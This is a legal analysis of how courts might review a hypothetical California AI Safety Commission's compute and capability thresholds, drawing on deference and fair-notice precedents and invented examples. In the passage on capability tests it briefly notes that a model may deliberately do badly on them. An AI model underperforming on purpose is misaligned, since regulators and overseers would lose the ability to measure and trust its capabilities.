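Section 2(b)(7) of Oldham's measure would have let "any person subject to this Act" challenge the threshold in court on three grounds. A company could have argued that the definition was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by substantial evidence, that it was inconsistent with the factors on which the commission had to make findings, or that it did not give fair notice of which systems it covered. Judges would have decided the fair-notice question for themselves, but on the other two grounds they would have reviewed the definition only for abuse of discretion. People who thought the commission too slow could separately have asked a court to make it act.

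The same standards applied to the criteria for capability expansions and to the definition of catastrophic harm. But a court would have considered afresh a company's claim that its mitigation duties were out of proportion to the harm it caused. A company could therefore have expected a court to review its duties more closely than whether the measure should cover it.

No judge has applied the clause because the measure was not on the November 2026 ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. But the clause's terms are standard, and California's courts have used them for decades.

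### Who could have sued

Birch, the hypothetical company with a large but mediocre model, could have sued under the clause if the commission's definition covered it. A labor union that thought the threshold too high could not have sued, because the measure put no duties on unions. A startup just below the threshold could not have sued either, even if it expected the next revision to cover it.

Both could probably have sued under section 11350 of the Government Code instead. "Any interested person" can sue under that section without first petitioning the agency, as Counsel Stack's *Cal. Government Code* shows. Nothing in the clause Oldham wrote made it exclusive. The commission might have argued that his narrower clause replaced the general one, but courts are reluctant to find that a new law has repealed an old one by implication. The union's route to court mattered because companies seldom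 complain that a threshold covers too few companies.

### How much California courts defer

Courts defer most to a regulation when lawmakers, or in this case voters, have delegated the power to make it. In *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Bd. of Equalization*, Brown (1998) explained for the California Supreme Court how such a regulation differs from an agency's interpretation of a statute. Yamaha had stored musical instruments in California and given some of them to people in other states. The state's tax board demanded use tax on those gifts, relying on a short published summary of its lawyers' opinion. An appeals court treated the summary almost as if it were a regulation, and the Supreme Court reversed. The summary was only the board's view of what a statute meant, so its weight depended on factors such as how carefully the board had considered the question and how consistently it had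 held that view. A rule made under delegated power, however, has "the dignity of statutes", and a court asks only whether the agency had authority to make it and whether it is reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose.

The commission's definition would have been a rule of the second kind, because the measure left the level of capability to be "determined by Commission regulation". Its informal advice would have carried less weight. If the regulation did not address whether compute used to generate training data counts, and the commission had written on its website that developers must count it, a court could have disagreed. Judges would also have decided for themselves whether the commission had stayed within its powers. A threshold based on how much electricity a model uses would have been vulnerable, since none of the five categories of harm is about energy.

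Within those powers, the court would have had to reconcile two tests that Oldham put in one sentence. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court checks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and connected them rationally to its choice. Under substantial-evidence review, it checks whether the record contains enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach the agency's finding. In *American Coatings v. South Coast Air etc. Dist* (2012), the California Supreme Court warned against conflating the two and described the first as more deferential. That case concerned a regional air district with its own rulemaking statute. For state agencies, section 11350 also requires substantial evidence for the finding that a regulation is reasonably necessary. The commission would probably have needed substantial evidence for its factual findings, such as which models passed its tests, but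 only a rational explanation for its policy choices, such as how many harmless models to cover to catch a dangerous one.

Even the stricter legal test is fairly lenient. Mosk (1995), in *Western States Petroleum Assn. v. Superior Court (Air Resources Bd.)*, compared it to an appeals court's review of a trial court's findings of fact. The court resolves conflicts in the evidence in favor of the finding and draws reasonable inferences to uphold it. If three experts had told the commission that a capability test was sound and five had disagreed, the three would have been enough for a judge to uphold the commission's finding that it was sound, provided their reasons were credible.

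#### Evidence the court would have ignored

In the 1995 case, an oil industry group challenged state rules on vehicle emissions and wanted to introduce eight pieces of scientific evidence that were not in the agency's record, which already ran to more than 5,000 pages. The court refused, reasoning that if opponents could hire an expert after losing, they could reopen any rule, and do so again after the next decision.

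Under Mosk's one narrow exception, a court may admit new evidence if it existed before the agency decided and the challenger could not, with reasonable diligence, have presented it in time. This exception could matter more for AI than for fuel, because companies keep much of the relevant evidence secret. Suppose the commission had relied on outside estimates of how much compute a rival used, and the rival published the true figure a month after the rule was adopted. That figure could qualify, because it existed before the decision and Birch had no way of getting it. A new benchmark result on a model released that month would not qualify, even if it badly undermined the rule, because it did not exist when the commission decided.

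Even the secret figure might not have helped Birch in a suit under section 11350. FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* lists the only evidence a court may consider in such a suit, including the rulemaking file, any finding of emergency, and documents the agency wrongly left out of the file, which may be used only to prove their omission. Birch would have done better to seek a writ of mandate as well, since the court recognized the exception in that kind of case. Section 11350 also bars the court from giving any weight to the Office of Administrative Law's approval, so the commission could not have defended its definition by pointing out that another agency had already checked it.

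Companies that take part early benefit from these limits. A company with good evidence against a threshold has to submit it during the comment period, even if that means revealing results it would rather keep private.

#### A sound rule with a bad calculation

A court can strike down a rule even when the agency had the authority and the evidence for it. In the California Supreme Court's *Western States Petroleum etc. v. State Bd. of Equalization* (2013), oil companies challenged a rule that valued a refinery's land and equipment together for property tax. Equipment loses value and land usually gains it, so valuing them as one unit raised the companies' taxes. The court found the rule consistent with the statute and the state constitution, but struck it down because the agency's estimate of its economic impact was inadequate.

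The board's staff had estimated the cost at $1.4 million a year by multiplying $7 billion of refinery land by 2 percent appreciation and then by a 1 percent tax rate. The refiners put the cost at $5 million to $10 million but gave no calculation of their own. The board still lost because the new tax burden depended on how much equipment depreciation the rule would offset, and the board could not explain why growth in land values measured that offset. The court required only "some factual basis" and reasoning that others could follow, and it accepted that agencies may rely on logical projections instead of collecting extensive data. It also noted that a rule can be valid even if it has a serious economic impact.

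The AI commission could easily have made a similar mistake. The measure capped yearly assessments at 0.5 percent of a company's California revenue. If the commission had estimated the cost of its threshold by multiplying the industry's revenue by that percentage, it would have left out testing, delayed releases and staff time, which might well cost more than the fees. A better estimate would have started with the companies the definition was likely to cover and priced each duty separately. That estimate could have been off by half and still survived a challenge, provided the commission showed where the numbers came from.

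#### Limits set ahead of the technology

*American Coatings* is the closest California precedent for an AI threshold, because it concerned limits that an agency had based partly on a forecast. The air district for greater Los Angeles limited how much polluting solvent various kinds of paint could contain. In 1998, only 3 percent of one large category of paint and 11 percent of another met the final limits, which took effect in July 2006. The paint makers' association argued that the district could not require technology that did not exist yet, and that its categories lumped together products with quite different uses.

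The California Supreme Court upheld the limits. The statute required the greatest reduction "achievable", and the court read this to include what industry could reasonably be expected to achieve by the deadline. The district had supported its forecast with a survey of products on sale, laboratory tests and a two-year outdoor trial that it commissioned, and the industry's own estimate that a new kind of paint takes five to seven years to develop. To overturn the district's choice of categories, the association had to show that the choice was irrational, and it had shown only that it preferred a different one. The district did not have to prove that no other categories would work.

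An AI commission could have used this reasoning to set a threshold slightly ahead of the evidence. Suppose the weakest dangerous model it had tested used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed sixfold a year. In less than five months, a model with the same abilities would need only 10^25. A threshold of 10^25 would then be a forecast, and the measure expressly required the commission to consider projected effects. But *American Coatings* rests partly on the word "achievable", which refers to the future, while Oldham's measure set the threshold at the level at which systems "pose" a material risk, in the present tense. A threshold a few months ahead of the tests seems safe under that wording, but one based on a five-year forecast would be harder to defend.

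### The federal test

Federal law would bind a federal agency, such as the Commerce Department if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. It would be only persuasive authority in a California court, but the tests are so similar that lawyers on both sides would cite it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal government had required car makers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts, then withdrew the requirement because it expected most makers to choose belts that drivers could detach. The Court held the withdrawal arbitrary because the agency had not explained why it did not consider requiring airbags alone, which would have avoided the problem with detachable belts.

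In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a case about swearing on television, the Supreme Court held that an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for it. The agency need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or upsets plans that people made in reliance on the old one. A developer that had committed billions of dollars to a data center because a planned model fell below the threshold would have a strong claim to that fuller explanation.

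Of two later Supreme Court decisions, one went against the agency and the other went in its favor. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court suspended a federal plan to reduce air pollution that crosses state borders because the EPA had calculated its limits for 23 states and had not adequately explained whether they still made sense if some of those states dropped out. An agency that set an AI threshold using tests of 60 models could face the same question if developers withdrew 20 of them before the rule took effect. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), e-cigarette makers claimed that the Food and Drug Administration had misled them about the evidence they needed to submit. The Court unanimously found that the agency's later decisions were consistent enough with its earlier guidance. Companies that treat loosely worded guidance as a firm promise may therefore lose similar challenges.

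*Loper Bright* affects these challenges less than its fame suggests. It ended *Chevron* deference, the federal courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but did not change the arbitrary-and-capricious test or the deference courts give to an agency's findings of fact.

*Loper Bright*, which overruled *Chevron* in 2024, does not bind California's courts when they apply California law, and they have decided questions of statutory meaning for themselves since long before that ruling. Mosk did cite *Chevron*, but in support of only one of his three reasons for deferring to the air board. The other two, the settled meaning of "substantial evidence" and the separation of powers between courts and the legislature, do not depend on *Chevron*.

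### How other numbers fared in federal court

The best-known failure of a numerical limit is the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) cap on the size of cable companies. Congress had told the FCC to stop large operators from unfairly blocking new channels, and the FCC barred any operator from serving more than 30 percent of subscribers. It reasoned that a new channel needed potential access to about 40 percent of the market, which the cap would preserve even if the two largest companies both refused to carry the channel.

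In *Time Warner Entertainment v. FCC* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the FCC's 40 percent figure for the sake of argument. It reasoned that if the danger was one company rejecting a channel, the cap could be 60 percent. To justify a 30 percent cap, the FCC had to assume that two companies would act together, and it had no real evidence that they would. The court applied a stricter test than usual because the cap limited speech, but the error would matter under an ordinary test too, since the 30 percent cap did not follow from the FCC's own premises.

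The FCC adopted the same 30 percent limit again, with a new calculation. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2009), the court threw out the limit as arbitrary because the FCC had not properly accounted for competition from satellite and telephone companies, which gave channels other ways to reach viewers. The court had told the FCC eight years earlier to consider satellite competition.

Courts uphold a number more often when the agency has studied the effects at several levels and explains its choice. In 2008 the EPA lowered its health standard for ozone from 0.08 to 0.075 parts per million. Its scientific advisers had recommended between 0.060 and 0.070, while industry groups and some states thought even 0.075 was too strict. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the same appeals court upheld the figure because the EPA had explained how it read uncertain studies at the lower levels. The court sent back a second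 ozone standard, meant to protect plants and other things besides health, because the EPA had not determined what level of protection was needed.

*American Coatings* also draws on *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1981), in which a federal court upheld limits on soot from diesel vehicles. The EPA had reasonably predicted how pollution controls would develop.

Designating a particular company raises a somewhat different problem. In 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American financial regulators, decided that the failure of the insurer MetLife could threaten the economy, which subjected the company to stricter supervision. In *MetLife v. FSOC* (2016), a federal trial judge canceled the designation. The council had promised in its own guidance to assess how likely a company was to get into distress, but it skipped that step without admitting the change. It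 also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The council appealed but later dropped the appeal.

California's AI commission would have made similar decisions about individual companies, because it had to publish a yearly list of those it regulated. If its published method called for 200 professional tasks and it tested Birch's model on 120, Birch could have argued that the commission had not followed its own rule, without challenging the threshold itself. A court would also have reviewed that decision more closely, since California uses substantial-evidence review when an agency applies a rule to one company's disputed facts.

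### A challenge to a 10^25 rule

Suppose the commission had rejected the worked definition, with its capability tests, as too complicated, and its final regulation read: *An AI system meets the Frontier Capability Threshold if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.* Birch sues because the rule covers its model, which used 2 × 10^26 FLOP but passes neither of the tests the commission tried out.

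In this invented example, the commission tested 60 models before making its decision and treated the 14 that passed at least one test as risky. The table compares four possible rules on those results.

| Rule | Risky models covered | Risky models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| More than 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 5 | 9 | 3 |
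| More than 10^25 FLOP and passes a test | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The last rule makes no mistakes here only because the tests determine which models count as risky. In practice, the tests would also misclassify some models.

#### The number

Birch first argues that 20 of the 34 models above the threshold are harmless. It adds that the commission seems to have copied a round number from the EU, while California's own SB 53 uses 10^26.

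The commission has a good answer to this challenge if it recorded its reasons when it set the threshold. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information, and the Legislature chose 10^26 for that purpose. On the commission's evidence, a 10^26 threshold would miss nine of the 14 risky models. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 would spare 12 harmless models but miss two risky ones. If covering a harmless model costs its developer $3 million a year, that change would save $36 million a year, or $18 million for each risky model no longer covered. The commission could reasonably decide that a model able to take over company networks might do far more damage than that. Another regulator might decide otherwise, and a California court would accept either choice.

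Relying on the European figure alone would be a mistake, because the commission would adopt the number without the right of rebuttal that makes it tolerable for developers like Birch.

This also weakens *American Coatings* as a precedent. The paint rule covered some products that could not easily meet its limits, but it let manufacturers average their emissions across products and sell old stock for up to three years. The statute also allowed a business facing closure to apply for a variance. The court mentioned this flexibility when it accepted the broad categories. A rule based only on compute has nothing comparable, and Oldham's measure gave covered companies no way to seek an exemption. Birch should press this point harder than the complaint about round numbers.

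#### The data

The commission tested its models in the summer of 2027. With efficiency growing sixfold a year, a capability that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the time of the tests would take about 3.9 × 10^24 when the rule takes effect in July 2028, so some dangerous models would already be below the threshold on its first day.

This argument does little for Birch, because old data is a reason to lower the threshold, and Birch's model would be above a lower one too. The union could use the argument in its own suit under section 11350, but courts judge a regulation on the record the agency had. If the commission acknowledged the trend and planned to revise the number within a year, the union would probably lose. It would have a fair chance if the commission ignored commenters' estimates of algorithmic progress, because the measure required findings on projected effects.

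Birch has a stronger argument if the compute figures are wrong. Kaplan's statement that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models would have been public for months when the commission began work. If the commission still used public estimates, and they were four times too high, the risky model it placed at 2 × 10^25 FLOP really used 5 × 10^24. The rule would miss that model, and the apparent pattern in the table might change a great deal. The commission could subpoena evidence, so it would struggle to explain why it had not asked the developers. Birch must raise this objection during the comment period. If the commission then checked the most important figures, its rule would be much easier to defend.

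#### The alternative it left out

The fourth rule in the table is the biggest legal risk to the commission, because the commission's own file shows that this rule covers every risky model it found and none of the 20 harmless ones. The California APA requires an agency to describe reasonable alternatives and explain why it rejected them, and in *State Farm* the federal agency lost because it had overlooked an obvious alternative.

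A regulator can have good reasons to reject capability tests. A company can't run them before it has trained the model, a model may deliberately do badly on them, and good tests are expensive to maintain. If the commission gave those reasons, with evidence that they mattered for the tests it had tried, a court would probably defer to it. Saying that the tests were too complicated would not be enough by itself, since the commission had just tested 60 models.

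The case would be even harder for the commission to defend if it had adopted the worked definition first and dropped the tests a year later. It would already have found in writing that models like Birch's did not pose a material risk, and under the reasoning in *Fox* it would have to explain why it no longer believed that. Birch might also have expanded its business on the assumption that the law did not apply to it.

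#### Missing findings

The measure required written findings on all six factors even if the commission used compute alone. A commission that had settled on a compute rule might write a long finding about compute and only a few lines on the other factors. Birch's second ground, inconsistency with the required factors, would fit such a case.

A finding can be unfavorable. The commission could state that it had looked for effects on democratic institutions at different levels of capability and found too little evidence to base a threshold on them. Saying nothing about democracy would be much riskier, and the commission's lawyers could not supply the missing finding in court. In the 2013 refinery case, the California Supreme Court considered the board's after-the-fact explanations and still could not find support for its calculation.

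Birch would find it easiest to prove that a finding is missing, because a judge needs no technical knowledge to see that a section is absent. The commission could also fix that omission more easily than any other defect, so a company that won on this ground alone might gain only a few months.

### A record that would survive

The commission would probably keep its 10^25 rule if it had done the following before adopting it:

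- obtained compute figures from developers for the models nearest the line, and explained how it handled the rest;
- compared the errors at several thresholds and said why it preferred covering harmless models to missing risky ones;
- considered a capability test as a second stage and given specific reasons for leaving it out;
- made a finding on each of the six factors, including those for which the evidence was thin;
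- estimated the cost by a method that an outsider could repeat;
- answered the main technical objections, and changed the rule where they were right.

The regulator would not need perfect data. Under the definition of necessity that Public.Law reproduces, the court considers "the totality of the record", so one weak study does not invalidate a rule that has other support. In *American Coatings*, the district rejected many of the industry's requests, but it had created several new categories when companies gave it good evidence, which helped to show that it had listened.

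It would still be safer to turn the 10^25 threshold into a presumption that a developer could rebut with its model's results on the published tests. Birch would then have a way out, and the commission would no longer need to defend 20 false alarms, though it would have to defend the tests against companies that scored badly on them.

### If the court set the rule aside

A judge who agreed with Birch could declare the regulation invalid but could not replace 10^25 with another number. Justice Joyce Kennard noted in a separate opinion in the refinery case that the board could reissue the same rule if it followed the proper procedure and still thought it was warranted. The commission could do the same, although ordinary rulemaking would take at least 87 days.

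The measure did not specify what would apply if a court struck down a definition before the commission had adopted another. If the court had struck down a revision, the previous definition would probably have applied again. Federal courts generally reinstate the previous rule when they invalidate a new one, as a federal appeals court did in *Paulsen v. Daniels* (2005), and the California APA restores the earlier text when an emergency amendment lapses. But Birch's challenge concerns the commission's first definition, and the only earlier test is the interim threshold, which lapsed for new companies in September 2027. If the court had struck down that first definition, a new company would have had no duties under the measure until the commission adopted another.

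Companies that had registered under the interim threshold remained under it until 60 days after the commission "publishes its initial definition". Birch would argue that the commission did publish one, that the 60 days ran out, and that a later court ruling against the definition cannot bring the interim threshold back. The commission would reply that an invalid definition does not count, so the 60 days never began. If the commission were right, winning the case would put Birch back under the interim threshold, which its model meets on compute alone. The word "publishes" supports Birch's reading, but a judge might prefer the one that keeps some protection in place.

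Oldham's severability provisions would not have settled this. They called for courts to preserve as much of the *Act* as possible if part of it was invalid, but did not mention the commission's regulations. The commission could have written a backup threshold into the definition, such as 10^26 FLOP, to apply if a court struck down the main test. The backup would have needed its own evidence and findings, or the court would have struck it down too.

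Instead of removing a faulty rule, federal judges sometimes send it back to the agency and leave it in force while the agency fixes it. Under *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), they weigh how serious the error is against the disruption that removing the rule would cause. This remedy would suit a rule that lacks a finding better than one whose number has no support. The court in *Comcast* declined to use it for the cable cap, partly because the FCC had already had a second chance.

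The agency could also fill the gap with an emergency regulation, but Birch could challenge that too. According to California Globe, a court may strike down an emergency rule if the facts the agency cites do not amount to an emergency, and losing a lawsuit probably does not qualify.

The agency's most practical protection may be to act before the judgment takes effect. The district adopted an earlier version of the paint limits in *American Coatings* in 1999. An appeals court ordered that version set aside because the district had made substantial changes without enough notice. Before the order issued, the district repeated the procedure and readopted most of the limits, so the 1999 version was never vacated. An AI commission that lost in the trial court could start a corrected rulemaking at once while it appealed.

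Companies would meanwhile have to comply unless a judge suspended the rule. The paint makers did not ask for a suspension, and the limits applied throughout their lawsuit, which ran from January 2003 to June 2012. A dispute about an AI threshold would be unlikely to last that long in its original form, because the commission had to review its definition every year, and each revision might make the pending case moot or require Birch to amend its complaint. Birch would therefore have a strong reason to seek a suspension in the first few months, when the judge would have little more than the rulemaking file and a preliminary view of who was likely to win.

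## Challenging the threshold for lack of fair notice

A company may be unable to tell whether its model meets a threshold, even if the threshold is rational and well supported by evidence. Lack of fair notice was the third ground for challenging the commission's definition under Oldham's measure, and the only one on which judges would have owed the commission no deference. This ground comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which bars a government from penalizing people under a rule they could not have understood.

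### From wages to nudity on television

A fair-notice challenge usually starts from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926). Oklahoma required contractors on public works to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality". A company building bridges near the town of Cleveland paid some of its laborers $3.20 a day. The state's labor commissioner insisted that the current rate was $3.60, although a survey by the commissioner had found local wages from $3.00 to $4.05. Each day of underpayment was a separate crime, punishable by a fine of up to $500 or six months in prison.

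The Court held the law void because people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". There was no single current rate, and two people walking away from a bridge would probably disagree about where its locality ended. But the Court accepted that a law may use technical terms if the people it covers know them well enough to apply them. "Floating-point operation" would easily qualify. "Training compute" is less certain, because engineers agree on most of what it includes but not all of it.

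Businesses have a harder time challenging vague laws because the U.S. Supreme Court applies a looser test to economic regulation. It reasons that a business can be expected to read the law before it acts and can often ask officials what it means. *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982) concerned an Illinois village that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop sued before the village had fined it, and the Court upheld the ordinance. The Court also tolerates more vagueness where the penalties are civil, or where a violation requires knowledge or intent. An agency can cure some vagueness later by adopting narrower regulations.

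*General Electric v. EPA*, decided by the federal appeals court in Washington in 1995, deals with a rule that is valid but unclear. General Electric drained toxic PCBs from old transformers, rinsed the transformers with a solvent, and distilled the solvent to reuse most of it. The EPA decided that its regulations required the company to burn the contaminated solvent without distilling it first, and fined the company $25,000. The court accepted the EPA's reading as permissible but canceled the fine. It found that a company acting in good faith could not have identified the requirement with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's public statements, and that the EPA itself had struggled to settle on a reading.

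The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in 2012, when the dispute over swearing on television returned to it. It had held in 2009 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could change its policy, but it now held that the FCC could not apply the new policy to broadcasts that came before it, because neither Fox nor ABC had fair notice (Justia, *Fed. Commc'n Comm'n v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*, 2012). ABC's stations had faced fines of about $1.24 million over a few seconds of nudity. The FCC had not fined Fox and promised not to hold the broadcasts against it, but the Court said that due process does not leave companies "at the mercy of *noblesse oblige*". An AI regulator therefore could not defend an unclear threshold by promising to enforce it leniently.

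Days earlier, in *Christopher v. SmithKline*, the Court had refused to hold drug companies to the Labor Department's new view of who was entitled to overtime pay. The department had first announced that view in a court brief, which did not give the companies enough notice, according to the law-firm newsletter *Supreme Court Reiterates That Federal Agencies Must Give Fair Notice*.

California's courts are also fairly tolerant of loose standards for businesses. In *Sunset Amusement Co. v. Board of Police Commissioners* (1972), the California Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles permit standard that referred to the public's peace, safety and general welfare, which is far vaguer than any compute threshold. The case arose when a roller-skating rink could not renew its permit after complaints about neighborhood disturbances. But it concerned permission to operate in the future, and a company facing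 a fine for past conduct would have a stronger claim to a clear rule.

### Attacking the definition or fighting a fine

A company can challenge a rule as written (a facial challenge) or argue that the rule was unclear as applied to its own conduct. Oldham's clause allowed a challenge to the commission's definition for "failing to provide fair notice of what systems are covered", which sounds like a facial challenge. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a company bringing a facial challenge to an economic regulation must show that the rule is vague in all its applications. The shop in that case lost because it sold roach clips, which the ordinance plainly covered, so it could not complain that the ordinance was unclear about ordinary pipes.

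Birch would have the same problem. Its model used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the interim threshold, so Birch could not rely on doubts about a model that used 9.9 × 10^25. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) may have helped challengers a little. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down part of a criminal sentencing law and rejected the idea that a vague law survives merely because it clearly covers some conduct. How far that reasoning extends to business regulation is uncertain. A California court might also have read Oldham's clause as a separate statutory right that was easier to use than the constitutional one.

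The clause covered only "the Commission's" definition, so it did not cover the interim tests, which Oldham wrote into the measure itself. A company could have challenged those tests, the least precise in the design, only under the state or federal constitution.

A company that waits until the commission penalizes it can argue, as in *General Electric*, that it lacked fair notice of what the rule required. If the argument succeeded, the court would normally cancel the penalty but leave the rule in force. The company would have to comply from then on, because it would have learned from the case what the rule meant. For most companies near the threshold, this defense would be more useful than a facial challenge but riskier, because they could raise it only after breaking the rule as the commission read it.

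How clear the rule had to be would depend partly on the penalties. Most of the measure's penalties were civil, which favors the looser test. But some violations could have cost a company $50 million, and an executive who knowingly failed to prevent one could have owed $1 million personally and lost the pay earned during the violation. The village in *Hoffman Estates* conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal" even though the maximum fine was $500. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, criticizes the Court for sorting laws into such blunt categories. That criticism applies here because a civil penalty of $50 million could harm a company much more than a small criminal fine.

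Oldham gave no reason for having judges decide fair notice *de novo*, but the choice makes sense. The commission's expertise would have helped it judge which models were dangerous, but it would have been a poor judge of whether outsiders could understand its definition, because it already knew what it had meant. Courts also normally decide constitutional questions for themselves, so the clause mostly confirmed their usual practice. The Office of Administrative Law would have checked the definition for clarity beforehand, but judges would not have been bound by its conclusion.

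### One training run, five totals

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula and uses another 10 percent on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.06 × 10^26. Under SB 53 the extra training counts, so the model is a frontier model. Oldham's interim test referred to "training compute exceeding 10^26 floating point operations" but did not define training compute.

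The developer could have argued that "training" meant only pre-training. A judge would probably have rejected this, because reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, and both SB 53 and the European Commission's guidelines count it. If the developer had already accepted that it was a frontier developer under SB 53, it could hardly have claimed surprise.

It is harder to tell exactly which computation counts. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation generates answers, and the rest adjusts the model's parameters. If generating answers takes three-quarters of that computation and the developer counts only the adjustments, the total is 9.84 × 10^25 operations and the model stays below the threshold.

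A similar question is whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. A model that uses all of its 400 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating 10 trillion tokens of training text takes about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding just that to the pre-training compute also takes the total past 10^26 FLOP.

Even the pre-training figure depends on how the developer counts operations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of the six in the formula. A developer that counts the operations its chips performed would then report a third more than one that uses the formula.

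| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, by the formula | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus parameter adjustments in reinforcement learning | 9.84 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus all reinforcement learning | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Pre-training, plus writing synthetic data | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Pre-training, including repeated calculations | 1.28 × 10^26 | Yes |

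The interim test also mentioned only floating-point operations, while SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, covers "integer or floating-point operations". On a literal reading, a developer that did part of its training in integer arithmetic could have left that part out of its count under the interim test. Developers rarely train large models that way, so the loophole would have mostly helped a developer that planned its training around it.

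Compute is harder to count for models built from other models. Merging combines the parameters of two trained models, for example by averaging them, and takes almost no computation. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, makes two specialized versions with another 5 × 10^24 each, and merges them. Counting the base once gives 6.5 × 10^25. Adding the full totals of the two versions gives 1.2 × 10^26, because it counts the base twice. The first answer is more sensible, but neither the interim test nor SB 53 expressly requires it.

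Neither text mentions distillation, and the ordinary meaning of the words probably favors the developer. If a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a small model on the output of a larger model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, few engineers would say the small model's training compute was 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator that wanted to count the larger model's compute would have to announce that rule before penalizing anyone.

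SB 53 has already produced different readings. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether a company that fine-tunes an open model must count the compute used to train the original. Curl thinks the statute "seems to say yes", so Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by adapting Qwen, an Alibaba model, for customer service. The question is reasonable, but the better reading is probably that Airbnb would not, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required compute. Curl also points out that Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it had used, so neither Airbnb nor the state could be sure of the total.

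Doubt about how to count compute would not make a compute threshold void, since every method in the table puts a run of 5 × 10^26 above it and a run of 10^25 below it. The doubt affects a narrow range of models, whose developers would have a decent defense against penalties if the regulator had not published a method. Oldham's measure instructed courts to construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes. A court could have followed that instruction by adopting the broader count for the future while still canceling a fine for past conduct.

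### Which exam, and who gives it?

The interim exam test required passes in three of five fields but did not specify the version of each exam, how many attempts a model could have, or whether it could search the web. These details can decide whether a model passes. For example, a model with a 30 percent chance of passing each of three exams has about a 3 percent chance of passing all three at the first attempt. With five independent attempts at each, the chance rises to about 58 percent.

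This resembles the problem in *Connally*, where Oklahoma argued that officials could discover the current wage by investigating, but an investigation produced only a range of wages. A model likewise has a range of scores on the same exam. ChatGPT's average on a practice accounting exam fell below or above the pass mark depending on how researchers asked the questions, and a developer could not have determined from the measure which score counted legally.

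Once a regulator fixes the conditions, the remaining uncertainty is about facts, which is mostly acceptable under due process. A developer may not know whether its model will solve 100 of 200 tasks, but it can run the tests and find out. The commission's own definition would have been much less vulnerable to a fair notice challenge than the interim test, because the commission had to publish its evaluations before applying them to any company.

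Publishing the test method would not have settled whose result counted. Suppose the threshold was 100 tasks, a developer followed the published method correctly and found that its model solved 97, and an evaluator working for the commission later recorded 103. The commission could reasonably have relied on its evaluator's result from then on, but penalizing the developer for the earlier period would have been hard to defend.

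Under the interim test, anyone's test results might have established that a model was covered. If a university laboratory had reported on March 1, 2027, that a company's model had passed its third exam, and the company met the other requirements, it would have had 60 days to register, until April 30. A company that first heard of the result on June 14 would already have been 45 days late. If the commission could treat a missing registration as a missing report, the penalty could have reached $2.25 million. The company could have argued that it had no way of knowing, and the commission could have replied that a developer of powerful models should test them itself.

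The status of an unchanged model can also change. For example, eight months after release, users may build software that lets the model solve 110 tasks instead of 90. The regulator then has good reason to cover the model, because the risk is real. But treating it as covered since its release would penalize the developer for not foreseeing what users would build.

### Zalando and the 45 million users

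The European fashion retailer Zalando has already disputed how to count users toward a regulatory threshold. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can designate an online platform as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU. Designation brings duties such as yearly risk assessments and independent audits. The Commission designated Zalando in April 2023, counting more than 83 million recipients.

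Zalando sells its own goods and also hosts other sellers, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the Act. It therefore wanted to count only people who had seen other sellers' offers. According to Pinsent Masons, it estimated that number from other sellers' share of sales. That share was 37 percent, and 37 percent of 83.3 million is about 30.8 million, well below the threshold.

The EU's General Court dismissed Zalando's challenge to its designation in September 2025. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that Zalando could not separate the users who had seen other sellers' information from those who had not, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it. Sales were a poor measure of how many users had seen the information, because a person can see an offer without buying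 anything.

Zalando also argued that the counting rules were too uncertain. The Commission had the power to specify a method but had not used it, so companies could arrive at different figures, as Euronews (2025) reported. The court held that this did not make the rules invalid. According to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), EU law requires rules to be clear and precise but not to remove all doubt, and it was up to each company to choose a reliable method that did not underestimate its number of users. Zalando said it would appeal.

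A regulator in an AI case could use similar reasoning. If a developer ran training and failed experiments on the same chips and kept no separate records, the regulator could count all the computation, because only the developer could have recorded the two separately. But Zalando received an individual decision, and its heavier duties began four months after the Commission notified it. Oldham's measure required companies to work out their own status and register, with penalties if they were wrong. The lack of a method is therefore more serious under Oldham's measure, and an American court would have more reason to object than the General Court had.

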